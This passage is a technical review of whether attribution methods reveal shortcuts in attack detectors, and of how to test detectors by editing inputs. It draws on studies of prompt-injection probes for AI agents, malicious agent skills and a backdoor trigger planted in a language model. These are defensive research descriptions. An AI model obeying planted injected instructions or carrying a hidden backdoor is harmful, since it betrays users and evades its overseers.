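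In a second, more convincing comparison, Adebayo and colleagues calculated the attributions for each background without an animal and used them to weight the ideal map. Integrated Gradients scored 0.85, and the 15 methods ranged from 0.78 to 0.98. The attributions therefore showed the planted shortcut.

The study then tested whether people would act on the attributions. Fifty-four participants played the role of testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with the model's predictions and attributions, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table shows the median ratings. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the picture.

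| Attributions shown | Normal model | Model that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 |

Most participants noticed that the second model's attributions did not highlight what they expected, but many did not reject it. With Integrated Gradients, the median rating was the same for both models. Participants rejected a model trained on a partly mislabelled set of pictures, but mostly because its predictions were wrong.

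Measuring the overlap avoids some of this difficulty because it replaces a visual impression with a number to compare with the overlap expected by chance. Someone still has to decide how low the overlap must be before the detector needs more work.

### Known and unknown shortcuts

The participants in the 2020 study could see the shortcuts, which were the sky and the bamboo. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations also help when nobody knows what the shortcut is. Their networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or named dog breeds. In each experiment, they added an artefact to the training images of one class only: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

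To confirm that a network relied on the artefact, they added it to images that the network had placed in other classes and measured how often the prediction switched to the class that had carried the artefact in training. They considered a network reliant on the artefact if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every artefact.

The next comparison of attributions uses the same similarity index as before. The table shows the Integrated Gradients results for the hospital tag. The ideal map puts all the attribution on the tag.

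| Comparison | What a high value would mean | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network relying on the tag, tag present, against the ideal map | The method finds a known shortcut | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Normal network, tag present, against the ideal map | The method raises a false alarm | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Network relying on the tag against normal network, tag absent | An unknown shortcut stays hidden | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

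The method found the tag reasonably well when the picture contained it. For dogs, however, the normal network's attributions matched the ideal map almost as closely, although that network did not use the tag. Similarly, in the watermark experiments by Clark and colleagues, uninformative watermarks received high attributions. For the blurred background, the values in the first row fell to 0.19, 0.17 and 0.31, so the method largely missed a shortcut that had no clear outline.

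Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the third comparison that attributions do not reveal an unknown shortcut. The Integrated Gradients figures support this only weakly. By the paper's rule of thumb, values between 0.2 and 0.4 indicate weak similarity, so the attributions of the two networks did differ. To judge whether this difference could have alerted anyone to the shortcut, we would need to know how much the attributions of two normal networks differ from each other.

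A study with 200 participants gives better support, although it tested SmoothGrad instead of Integrated Gradients. The researchers warned participants in half of the experimental conditions about possible artefacts. Without a warning, participants gave the faulty models a median rating of 3 with every type of explanation. With a warning, the median fell to 2 only for participants who saw results from TCAV. This method measures how sensitive a model is to a concept the user has defined with example images, so the user has to suspect the right concept first.

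According to Adebayo and colleagues, attributions can confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspects. They tested only images and did not know whether the findings would apply to time series.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the similarity index was a poor measure. They constructed ideal heatmaps for two kinds of network, one that relied on a stripe and one that ignored it. When the stripe was in the picture, the first heatmap highlighted only the stripe and the second only the shape. Their similarity should have been low, but it was 0.990, and for heatmaps of pure noise it was 0.996. This weakens both the earlier study's false-alarm figures and its conclusion about unknown shortcuts.

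Cardozo and colleagues instead measured how much information the heatmaps contained. For each artefact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They used 70 networks of each kind to train a second classifier, which received a heatmap and predicted which kind of network it came from. They tested this classifier on heatmaps from the remaining 60 networks. An accuracy of 50% would mean the heatmaps gave it no useful information.

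The table shows its accuracy with Integrated Gradients heatmaps on two sets of computer-generated shapes. The "unaffected" images did not contain the artefact and belonged to classes whose training images never contained it.

| Artefact | dSprites: all images | dSprites: unaffected images | 3dshapes: all images | 3dshapes: unaffected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
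| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

The heatmaps evidently contained a lot of information about the shortcut, even for unaffected images, where people could see no obvious sign of it. But the second classifier had learned from 140 networks labelled by whether they relied on the shortcut, and an analyst normally has one detector and no such collection. The classifier may also have recognised some other side effect of training on altered images. The reply therefore shows that the information exists, but it doesn't give an analyst a way to extract it when the shortcut is unknown.

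### Known events and unknown shortcuts

The check on malicious events falls between these cases, because the analyst knows which events should matter but not which shortcuts the detector may have learned. Knowing which events should matter makes the analyst's task easier than that of the unwarned participants, who had to recognise from a picture that something was wrong. The analyst only has to find that much of the attribution lies outside the malicious events, whether on the virus scan or on an event that nobody suspected.

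A false alarm is still possible. If the virus scan has an unusual embedding, Integrated Gradients may give it a high attribution even though the detector hardly uses it, and the overlap will then be too low.

The check can also miss a shortcut that does not occur in the sessions examined. Suppose a detector raises the alarm for password copying or a virus scan, and the labelled attacks come from a daytime exercise during which no scan ran. The password copying would get all the attribution, and the overlap would be 100%. The labelled sessions should therefore include some from the same source as the training attacks, where any shortcut is most likely to occur.

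The nearest equivalent of the blurred background is a cue present throughout the session. For example, the software that simulated the attacks might have rounded every timestamp to the nearest second. If a detector relied on this rounding, its attribution would spread across both malicious and harmless events. The overlap would be close to chance, but no single event would stand out as the cause. Adding up the attributions for each field, such as the timestamp, across all events might reveal the cue.

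### An impossibility theorem

The image experiments covered particular networks and shortcuts, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general result about what an attribution reveals of a model's behaviour near a given input. It applies to every method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linearity here means that if the output is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function.

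For such a sum, these properties determine the attribution completely. If $f_i$ is the function for input $i$, then

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$$

The attribution depends only on the function's values at the actual input and at the reference, so whether the function rises or falls at the actual input doesn't affect it.

Suppose a context event records a backup of 1 gigabyte, and the reference is 0. Three detectors use the size of the backup, $x$, in different ways:

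| Detector | Contribution of the backup to the score | Attribution at $x = 1$ | Change in score if $x$ rises to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | $x/2$ | 0.5 | +0.05 |
| Q | $x$ up to 0.5, then constant | 0.5 | 0 |
| R | $x$ up to 0.75, then $1.5 - x$ | 0.5 | −0.10 |

An analyst cannot tell from an attribution alone, whether it is 0.5 or zero, if a slightly larger backup would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged. For example, if the contribution rose to 0.5 and then fell back to 0 at $x = 1$, the attribution would be zero, but a slightly larger backup would still change the score.

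The theorem extends this to any two hypotheses about how the output behaves when one input varies within a certain range. Suppose an analyst chooses between the hypotheses using only the attribution. The specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and the sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the least favourable model that fits the hypothesis. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

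$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee a better result than guessing.

The proof assumes that the reference, or at least some of the references if there are several, lies outside the range in question. It also assumes that the models under consideration are varied enough to combine the behaviour in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Moderately large networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, meet the second assumption. A GRU computes smooth functions, but it can presumably approximate the same shapes.

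Because training may rarely produce the least favourable model, Bilodeau and colleagues also examined average performance, using simple models such as $F = ax^2 - x$ with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. Suppose the references average 0 and their squares average 0.6. At $x = 1$ the attribution is $0.4a - 1$, while the slope is $2a - 1$. For any $a$ between 0.5 and 2.5, the attribution is negative although increasing $x$ would raise the output. This happens for about 30% of the models, within the 25% to 50% range that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for examples of this kind.

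They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. They tested whether the attributions revealed how a network's output changed when a feature changed by up to 10% of its range. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

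### What escapes the theorem

The theorem does not apply to linear models, because their slope is the same everywhere and the attribution reveals it. The plain gradient is also reliable for questions about extremely small changes. For other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the model repeatedly on changed inputs. Suppose the output can change no faster than the input, and an analyst wants to detect a change in output of at least 0.01 when one input varies by up to 0.05. By their formula, five random evaluations find such a change with a probability of $1 - 0.6^5$, or 92%. The number of evaluations needed rises steeply with the number of inputs, and they estimate that ten inputs would take about 20,000.

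Cardozo and colleagues' results do not contradict the theorem either. Their second classifier only had to distinguish between networks trained with two known procedures, whereas the theorem covers every model that fits a hypothesis.

The theorem is also less directly relevant to removing a whole event, because removal moves the event all the way to the reference. If a detector adds up separate contributions, an event's attribution equals the effect of replacing it with the reference. The outputs of detectors P, Q and R would all fall by exactly 0.5 if the backup were 0.

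Attributions become ambiguous about removal when events interact. Compare the earlier example of password copying, log-on and virus scan with a detector that simply adds up the three events:

$$F = 2x_1x_2 + x_3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad G = x_1 + x_2 + x_3$$

When all three events are present, Integrated Gradients gives each an attribution of 1 for both $F$ and $G$, so both detectors have an overlap of 67%. Without the password copying, $F$ falls by 2 and $G$ by only 1. An intruder who found another way to get the password would be much harder for $F$ to catch.

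### References and disagreement between methods

Bilodeau and colleagues calculated Integrated Gradients with two references, one with every feature at its average and one with every feature at its minimum. The average reference generally performed worse, but both were often close to guessing. They note that choosing the right reference in advance requires detailed knowledge of the data and the model. The choice of reference also made a large difference in the CLEVR-XAI benchmark. An overlap between attributions and malicious events is therefore hard to interpret unless the reference is stated.

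Attribution methods can also disagree about the same detector even when both are calculated correctly. For $F$ above, multiplying each input by its gradient gives 2, 2 and 1, so the malicious events get 80% of the total instead of the 67% they get from Integrated Gradients. Multiplying by the gradient describes the effect of small changes around the actual session, while Integrated Gradients divides the whole difference in output from the reference among the inputs. LIME and Integrated Gradients disagreed more seriously on the vulnerability detector described earlier, where they gave the same function call opposite signs.

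*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a milder disagreement in a model that detects harmful comments. SHAP concentrated the attribution on a few words, while Integrated Gradients spread it more widely. The paper suggests that Integrated Gradients takes more context into account but is harder for people to read. The comparison did not establish which words the model relied on, so it cannot show which method was more faithful. Spreading the attribution more widely can lower the malicious events' share even if they keep the top ranks, which is another reason to report both share and rank.

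Adebayo et al. (2020, 2022) note that attributions are easy to manipulate and that researchers have trained models to give misleading ones.

### Evidence from text and language models

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) is the planted-shortcut experiment closest to a recurrent detector. It planted shortcuts in text classifiers based on LSTMs or on BERT, a transformer. Each shortcut was a single word, a word in a certain context, or two words in a certain order. Integrated Gradients gave very poor results in some settings, and a method that worked well for one model or shortcut could fail for another. A method that finds a single suspicious event may therefore still miss a pair of events when the detector can recognise the attack only from their order.

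For simple word combinations in BERT, the paper recommends the length of the plain gradient vector, which has no sign. Poerner and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients became much less accurate when they used only the length of the averaged gradient. But they had to find evidence for one particular topic among several, whereas finding a word that determines the label doesn't require knowing which label it supports.

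*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) still uses Integrated Gradients as a baseline, comparing it and LIME with a new method for detecting shortcuts in a transformer's attention heads, the parts that pass information between words. A GRU has no attention heads, so the method would not work on it without changes.

The 2026 results for language models are mixed. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions for 116 internal features with the effects of changing those features. The size of the Integrated Gradients attributions had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects in one experiment and 0.28 in another. This is better than chance, but even the higher correlation accounts for only about 8% of the variation. The sign of the attributions did not reliably predict the sign of the effects.

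This last result is a problem for the overlap, which should count only events that raised the score. The 2018 randomisation test gave a reason to keep the signs, because the signs changed when the network did. But a sign can depend on the network and still be wrong about whether changing an input would raise or lower the score. The new experiments tested features inside language models, so they do not establish that the signs are equally unreliable for input events.

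*LLM Forensics* (2026) planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made a language model switch to French. The paper used gradient times activation, a close relative of gradient times input, to find the internal features responsible. Some features in the late layers got high attributions because they helped produce the French output, but changing them did not control the backdoor. This confirms, in a case where the trigger was known, that something can get a high attribution without controlling the behaviour.

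Other results are more favourable to attribution in general. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested LIME and two versions of SHAP on 100 decisions by a small language model. Removing the words they ranked highest lowered the predicted probability more than removing random words did. The methods also did better than a ranking based on removing one word at a time. This supports a less pessimistic reading of Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, since attributions can beat guessing at choosing which words to remove. However, the study did not test Integrated Gradients.

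The result of that comparison also depended on whether the researchers measured the change in logits or in probability. The version of SHAP that explained logits did significantly better than the ordinary version on logits, but the two were indistinguishable on probability. An attribution method can therefore look better simply because it explains the model's output on the same scale that the test uses.

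Faithfulness scores also depend on how a test removes words. *ICE* (2026) found this across seven models and six languages, for both gradient and attention attributions. In one model, gradients scored 73.4% on French text and attention 59.6%, but in another model attention scored slightly higher on German text, at 82.7% to 80.4%. The choice of attribution method made less difference on long film reviews than on short ones. An analyst should therefore test the attributions on the detector itself, using sessions of realistic length and more than one way of replacing events.

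## Testing reliance by changing the events

An analyst can test directly whether a detector relies on certain events by changing them and comparing the scores. Attributions help the analyst choose which events to change first, but they cannot replace the comparison. The main difficulty is that an edited session may differ from real sessions in ways the analyst did not intend.

### Replacing the most attributed events

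In the simplest test, the analyst swaps the events with the highest attributions for ordinary harmless ones, scores the session again, and compares the drop in score with the drop from replacing the same number of random events. The Lopez session has only 45 possible pairs of events, so the analyst can try them all. If classifier A simply added up the events' contributions, replacing events 5 and 7 would lower its score by 0.75, compared with 0.18 for an average pair.

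Classifier B would pass this test almost as easily, because replacing the start and end of the virus scan would lower its score by 0.70. The test therefore supports the claim that the attributions are faithful but does not show that the detector relies on the attack.

Random pairs are also a weak baseline. If the top events are all late log-ons, the analyst should compare them with other late log-ons. Redundant events can hide each other's effect, so the analyst should replace one event, then two, and so on. Replacing events is usually better than deleting them, because a deletion shortens the session and moves every later event one step earlier, which may itself change a recurrent network's output.

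### Separating the attack from its context

In two further edits, the analyst selects events by their labels instead of their attributions. The first edit replaces the malicious events with harmless ones and keeps the context. The second moves the malicious events into an unrelated harmless session and adjusts the machine and account names to fit.

Suppose a detector gives a set of attack sessions a mean score of 0.95. Replacing the malicious events lowers the mean to 0.70. Inserting those events into new sessions raises the mean score of the new sessions from 0.05 to 0.40.

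| | Original context | New context |
|---|---|---|
| With the malicious events | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| With harmless events in their place | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Removing the attack lowers the score by 0.25 in the original context and by 0.35 in the new one, or 0.30 on average. Changing the context lowers it by 0.55 with the attack and by 0.65 without it, or 0.60 on average. Making both changes lowers the score by 0.90, and the context accounts for two thirds of that drop. The detector therefore depends mostly on context, even if Integrated Gradients put 83% of the attribution on the malicious events.

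The 0.70 is the clearer sign of a fault. A session without an attack is harmless, so its score should not be this high unless the event labels missed part of the attack and the analyst left it in. The 0.40 is harder to interpret because context can affect the score for good reasons. For example, the score should fall if the analyst moves the administrator's log-on from WS-17 to a session on the administrator's own computer.

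The splice itself can also change the score. The analyst can measure this by moving harmless events of the same types into the same new sessions. If that alone raises the mean from 0.05 to 0.30, the attack contributes only 0.10 of the 0.40. Looking at individual sessions also helps, because a mean of 0.70 could come from a score near 0.70 in every session or from scores near 1 in 70% of them and near 0 in the rest.

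In *LatentTriad*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a similar two-by-two test for malicious "skills" (packages of instructions and scripts that extend an AI agent). Their detector classifies the hidden states that a language model forms while it reads the user's task and the skill. Each package looked either harmless or suspicious and contained either a harmless or a malicious operation, with 57 packages in each of the four groups. The detector ranked the malicious operation above its harmless counterpart in 94.7% of pairs with one language model and in all pairs with another. A competing detector gave both packages in every pair the same score, so it had not responded to the operation.

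### Matched pairs

An analyst who can record the same activity with and without an attack does not need to splice events. Kale and Vishwanath (*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, 2026) did this for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an e-mail, file or web page that an AI agent will read. They tested linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a language model's hidden states, with six open models in a simulated bank, office, chat service and travel agency.

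A standard evaluation tests whether probes can distinguish the moment just after the agent reads an injection from other moments in attacked conversations. The probes had a median AUC of 0.99 on it. But the injections arrived at predictable moments and usually made the text longer, so a probe could have used either cue. Kale and Vishwanath therefore built five test cases for the same moment in the same task. The table shows the median share that the standard probes flagged at a threshold of 0.5, in applications that also supplied training data.

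| Test case | What the agent has just read | Correct response | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | The attacker's request in a formatted block, signed with the user's name | Alarm | 100% of the attacks that fooled the agent |
| Plain-text attack | The same request without the formatting | Alarm | 98% |
| Clean twin | The ordinary text without the injection | No alarm | 80% |
| Harmless look-alike | The formatted block with a harmless notice inside | No alarm | 98% |
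| Harmless instruction | A sentence meant for a human, such as a reminder to bring a laptop | No alarm | 90% |

The clean twins correspond to the sessions that scored 0.70 in the invented case. They contain no attack, but the probes flagged four in five of them. The probes had also learned something about the injections, because they still ranked attacks above their clean twins with a median AUC of 0.87.

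These pairs are unusually well matched. Kale and Vishwanath replayed a sample of the clean conversations for four of the models and inserted the injections. In 85% to 89% of cases, the result was identical to the attacked conversation's text. Two recordings of a computer network would never match so closely, because other users and programs behave differently each time. The nearest equivalent is to replay one recorded session in a test network, once with the red team's actions and once without.

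### Changing one field

To test whether a detector relies on an account name, the analyst changes only the name and compares the scores. For the test account rt-test from the earlier example, the analyst should replace rt-test with an ordinary employee's name in the attack, and also put rt-test into harmless sessions. If the attack's score drops sharply and the harmless sessions score much higher, the detector relies on the name.

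The name has to be changed consistently across events, since a log-on by one person followed by a log-off by another makes no sense. The new name should also come from the training data, because other names may have untrained embeddings. Some changes also alter the meaning of the event. If M. Lopez's name replaces the administrator's, the log-on to the file server may become more or less suspicious.

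Kale and Vishwanath's data contain a possible shortcut of this kind. In each application, the simulated attacks reuse the same attacker's bank account or e-mail address, and Kale and Vishwanath did not test fresh ones. The improved probes described below ranked attacks above their clean twins with an AUC of 0.98 in familiar applications and 0.92 in new ones, where none of the old account details occur. The probes evidently work without those details, but the drop of 0.06 does not measure how much they relied on them, because everything else about the application changed too.

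### Training a classifier on context alone

An analyst can use a second classifier to test whether the context contains a shortcut. The analyst removes the malicious events from the attack sessions, trains the classifier on what remains, and measures how well it separates attack sessions from harmless ones. The harmless sessions need similar removals, because the classifier could otherwise recognise the attacks by their missing events.

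If the new classifier does no better than chance, the original detector's accuracy probably does not come from context alone. High accuracy would show only that a shortcut is available. The original detector may not use it, and the context may contain legitimate clues, such as unlabelled preparations for the attack.

Three recent studies found that classifiers could score highly with very little information. Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers, such as the step in the conversation and the length of the text. Without access to the words or the hidden states, it reached an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 in familiar applications and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. Its AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 against clean twins.

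Yu and colleagues examined a benchmark of attacks that combine several skills. Each attack and its harmless counterpart use the same skills but differ in the workspace, which is the files and settings around them. A classifier that used only word frequencies in the workspace reached an AUC of 0.98 on one kind of attack and 1.00 on the other. They point out that this does not prove that their detector relies only on workspace cues, but accuracy on this benchmark cannot show that the detector has learned how the skills interact.

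Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, studied detectors that decide whether a single function contains a security flaw. They examined samples from three popular datasets and confirmed 151 vulnerable functions. Every one of them could be identified as vulnerable only with code or other information from outside the function, yet published detectors score well on these datasets.

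To look for an explanation, Risse and colleagues trained a gradient boosting classifier on word counts, without any information about the order or structure of the code.

| Dataset | Measure | Best published detector | Word counts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | F1 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Devign | F1 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Devign | Accuracy | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| DiverseVul | F1 | 0.48 | 0.11 |

The BigVul result is striking, but the F1 for Devign is less so, because a classifier that flagged everything in a dataset with equal classes would score 0.67. Word counts also failed on DiverseVul. Some of the predictive value of word counts may be legitimate, since a function that copies memory is more likely to be vulnerable than one that prints the date. Risse and colleagues acknowledge that they did not prove that existing detectors use such cues.

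Word counts differ from context alone because they include words from the vulnerable lines. The equivalent for an attack detector would be a classifier that uses only how often each type of event occurs and ignores the order of events. If that classifier is as accurate as a GRU, the GRU's high accuracy is no evidence that it has learned anything about their order.

None of the three studies tested a recurrent classifier of events. Kale and Vishwanath used linear probes, Yu and colleagues trained logistic classifiers on hidden states, and Risse and colleagues classified single functions. An analyst can borrow their test designs, but their results are weak evidence of how often recurrent attack detectors rely on context.

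### When edited sequences are unlike real ones

An edit can change a detector's score by removing something important or by producing a session unlike any in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with the average colour. The original network classified 76.68% of the unaltered pictures correctly, but only 0.5% of the altered ones. New networks trained on altered pictures reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there, but the original network could not use it.

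Meaningless additions can also raise a score. When Yu and colleagues padded harmless skills with text that had no effect, their detector's false-alarm rate rose from 32–41% to 63–80%, depending on the language model. These rates come from a selected subset and are much higher than the detector's usual rate. Still, the increase shows why harmless sessions need the same edits as attacks.

Realistic replacements reduce the problem. The analyst can take harmless events from the same account, machine and time of day, and keep log-ons before log-offs. The analyst can then train a separate classifier to distinguish edited harmless sessions from unedited ones. If it does so easily, the edits leave traces that the detector may also respond to.

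#### Graded changes with controls

Yu and colleagues used a more gradual approach. They took 100 pairs of harmless and malicious skills and calculated the average difference $\Delta$ between the hidden states for their operations. They then added part of this difference to the harmless skill's states $h$:

$$h' = h + d\,\Delta, \qquad d = 0.25,\ 0.5,\ 1$$

As a control, they added random vectors of the same length. If the detector responds to what makes the operation malicious, its score should rise with the dose $d$, and by more than it does with the random vectors. This happened with all seven language models. For the 51 to 61 pairs per model that the detector had originally classified correctly, the full dose turned a "pass" into a "block" 34.5 to 66.1 percentage points more often than the random vectors did.

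However, random vectors are a weak control. In a separate test with a simpler classifier, replacing the states with those of a matched operation from the other class shifted the logit by 2.4 to 2.9, while random vectors of the same length hardly shifted it. But states from a mismatched operation still produced 36% to 41% of the full shift, so a large part of the effect may come from inserting any plausible operation.

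Another experiment by Yu and colleagues changed how the skills were connected. With one model, the verdict flipped in 14.3% of cases where the change affected the risk and 14.9% of cases where it did not. They conclude that this intervention did not isolate an effect of risk. If they had tested only changes that affected the risk, the flips could have looked like evidence that the classifier recognised dangerous combinations.

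These experiments edit hidden states, which no attacker can do directly, and the edited states may not correspond to any real skill. An analyst could run a similar test on a GRU by measuring how its state changes after the password copying, then adding part of that change to the state of a harmless session. This would show whether the later layers respond to the change, but the analyst should still confirm the result by editing actual events.

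#### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues propose a different remedy, called remove and retrain (ROAR). It removes the inputs with the highest attributions from every training and test example and trains a new network on the modified data. If accuracy falls more than it does after random removal, the removed inputs were more informative than randomly chosen ones.

On three collections of photographs, Integrated Gradients did worse than random removal at every removal level from 10% to 90%. Squaring the attributions before ranking them made it slightly better than random, so part of the poor result may come from how the test treated negative attributions. Hooker and colleagues also used a black reference image and only 25 steps. But *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found a similar weakness. Accuracy on small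 photographs did not fall until 70% of the pixels ranked highest by Integrated Gradients were gone.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the benchmark favours blurry attribution maps, and *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that several studies found pitfalls in replacing removed inputs with a fixed value. One such pitfall for event data is that, if attributions determine which events to remove, the new network may be able to identify attack sessions from the positions of the replaced events.

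More importantly, retraining doesn't show whether the original model relied on the removed inputs. Hooker and colleagues illustrate their method with 16 inputs, of which only four contain information about the label. When they removed the other 12 first, the accuracy of the original linear model fell quickly, but retrained models lost no accuracy. All 16 inputs share a source of noise, so the original model could use the 12 uninformative inputs to cancel it, as with the backup record in the earlier example. The original model therefore did depend on those inputs, although Hooker and colleagues treat the early fall in its accuracy as misleading.

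Retraining is therefore the right way to find out whether the *data* contain a shortcut, as in the test with context alone. The analyst has to change an existing detector's inputs to find out whether it uses that shortcut.

### Planting a shortcut to test the whole check

An analyst can also test the check itself by running it on a detector built with a known fault. Earlier experiments planted shortcuts in images to judge attribution methods, but this one tests every choice in the check, including the reference input, the number of steps, the chance level and the cutoff for low overlap.

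For example, the analyst could add a harmless printer message to 90% of the attack sessions and 10% of the harmless ones, then train five detectors on the result. The analyst would train five more on unaltered data, and another five on data with the message in half of the sessions in each class. Adding the message to new harmless sessions should raise the first five detectors' scores, which would confirm that they rely on it. The analyst would then run the Integrated Gradients check on all 15 detectors, using test sessions that contain the message.

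If the check works, the overlap should be clearly lower for the first group than for the other two. The probability is 1 in 252 that all five detectors with the shortcut would, by chance, have a lower overlap than all five trained on unaltered data. The third group tests whether a conspicuous message alone causes a false alarm.

A check that finds a planted printer message may still miss other shortcuts, so several kinds are worth planting, such as a particular order of harmless events or a rounded timestamp in every event. A special account name in the malicious events would test the check's known blind spot.

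### Repairing the data

If these tests show that a detector relies on irrelevant context, the best first step is to change the training data. For the virus scan, this means adding daytime attacks and harmless night-time sessions that include the scan.

Kale and Vishwanath provide the clearest evidence that such additions work. They trained the same simple classifier twice, once on the standard data and once on data with "matched negatives", mainly clean twins and harmless look-alikes. They also added plain-text attacks so that formatting alone would not indicate an injection. In familiar applications, the median false-alarm rate fell from 59% to 17% on clean twins, from 95% to 11% on look-alikes and from 81% to 33% on harmless instructions. The share of plain-text attacks flagged hardly changed, from 97% to 96%.

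Matching mattered more than the amount of data. When each addition was tested separately, clean twins reduced false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while the same number of clean examples from other points in the conversation reduced them only to 45%. A few harmless sessions recorded under the same conditions as the attacks may therefore help more than many ordinary ones.

The repair had limits. In new applications, the share of plain-text attacks flagged at the same threshold fell from 89% to 58%. In familiar applications, the improved probes still flagged 49% of harmless notices in two formats that the training look-alikes had not used. Risse and colleagues earlier described a similar problem in vulnerability detectors, which overfitted to the particular code rewrites used in training. An analyst should therefore test a repaired detector with kinds of edits that were not used in the repair.

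### Penalising attributions during training

Sometimes the analyst cannot collect better data but knows that certain inputs are irrelevant. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty to the training error whenever the model is sensitive to such inputs:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2$$

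Here $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the ordinary training error plus a small penalty on large weights. The mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 if input $d$ of example $n$ is irrelevant and 0 otherwise, $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on masked inputs. For the Lopez session, the mask would cover the embeddings of the virus scan. It should not cover all the context events, because a good detector may need some of them.

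With two classes, the derivative in the formula equals $(1 - 2p)$ times the gradient of the logit, where $p$ is the attack probability. The penalty is therefore zero at $p = 0.5$, where the detector is undecided. Penalising the gradient of the logit directly would avoid this.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. The comparable test figure for the ordinary version of the dataset was 96%. They report that penalising the gradients on the square overcame the problem.

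In another experiment, Ross and colleagues trained a network on small coloured images that could be classified by either of two rules. The network always learned the rule about the corners. When they penalised it for relying on the corners, it learned the other rule. They needed masks marking the corners for about 5% of the training examples, or for only 50 examples if every batch included some of them.

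These networks were small and had no recurrence, and the irrelevant regions were easy to mark. In event data, a shortcut may be spread over many events, and the builders have to know about it before they can mask it.

### Training on event labels

Event labels can also help during training if the network produces a score after each event as well as for the whole session, and the training error includes both. In the Lopez session, the labels would mark events 5 and 7 as malicious and the virus scan as harmless. This should make the network less likely to score the scan itself as an attack, but the labels are expensive and the network may still use other shortcuts. A detector that recognises only the name rt-test would get every event label right. The score for event 7 also depends on the hidden state, so the scan could still affect whether the network scores a later log-on as malicious.

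The prompt-injection study gives some indirect evidence that finer labels are not enough. The standard probes had a separate label for every moment in a conversation, yet they flagged most clean twins. The matched examples reduced these false alarms, and they would probably be needed with event labels too. None of the studies described here tested event-label training on a recurrent attack detector.

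### Why a trained attribution is no longer an independent check

Ross and colleagues base their penalty on the premise that explanations faithfully describe the model, so changing the explanation should change the model's behaviour. But training can also lower the penalty by changing the attribution without changing the model's behaviour.

Suppose a detector responds to the administrator's log-on, $x_7$, only while the virus scan, $x_3$, is running:

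$$F = g(x_3)\,x_7$$

This is the gate from the earlier example, where the attribution of the context event, the scan, equals the threshold. Training that penalises attribution on the scan can lower the threshold from 0.9 to 0.1. The overlap then rises from 10% to 90%, but the output for every real session stays the same, and the detector still misses every attack without a scan.

A penalty on plain gradients has the same weakness, because a saturated gate has a gradient close to zero even when the output depends entirely on whether the scan runs.

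Such penalties can still be useful, since they changed which rule the model used in the experiment with coloured images. But a high overlap after this kind of training may only show that the training achieved its target. A different attribution method helps little if it depends on the same gradients. A better test is to replace or add the virus scan in sessions that had no role in training and measure how much the score changes.
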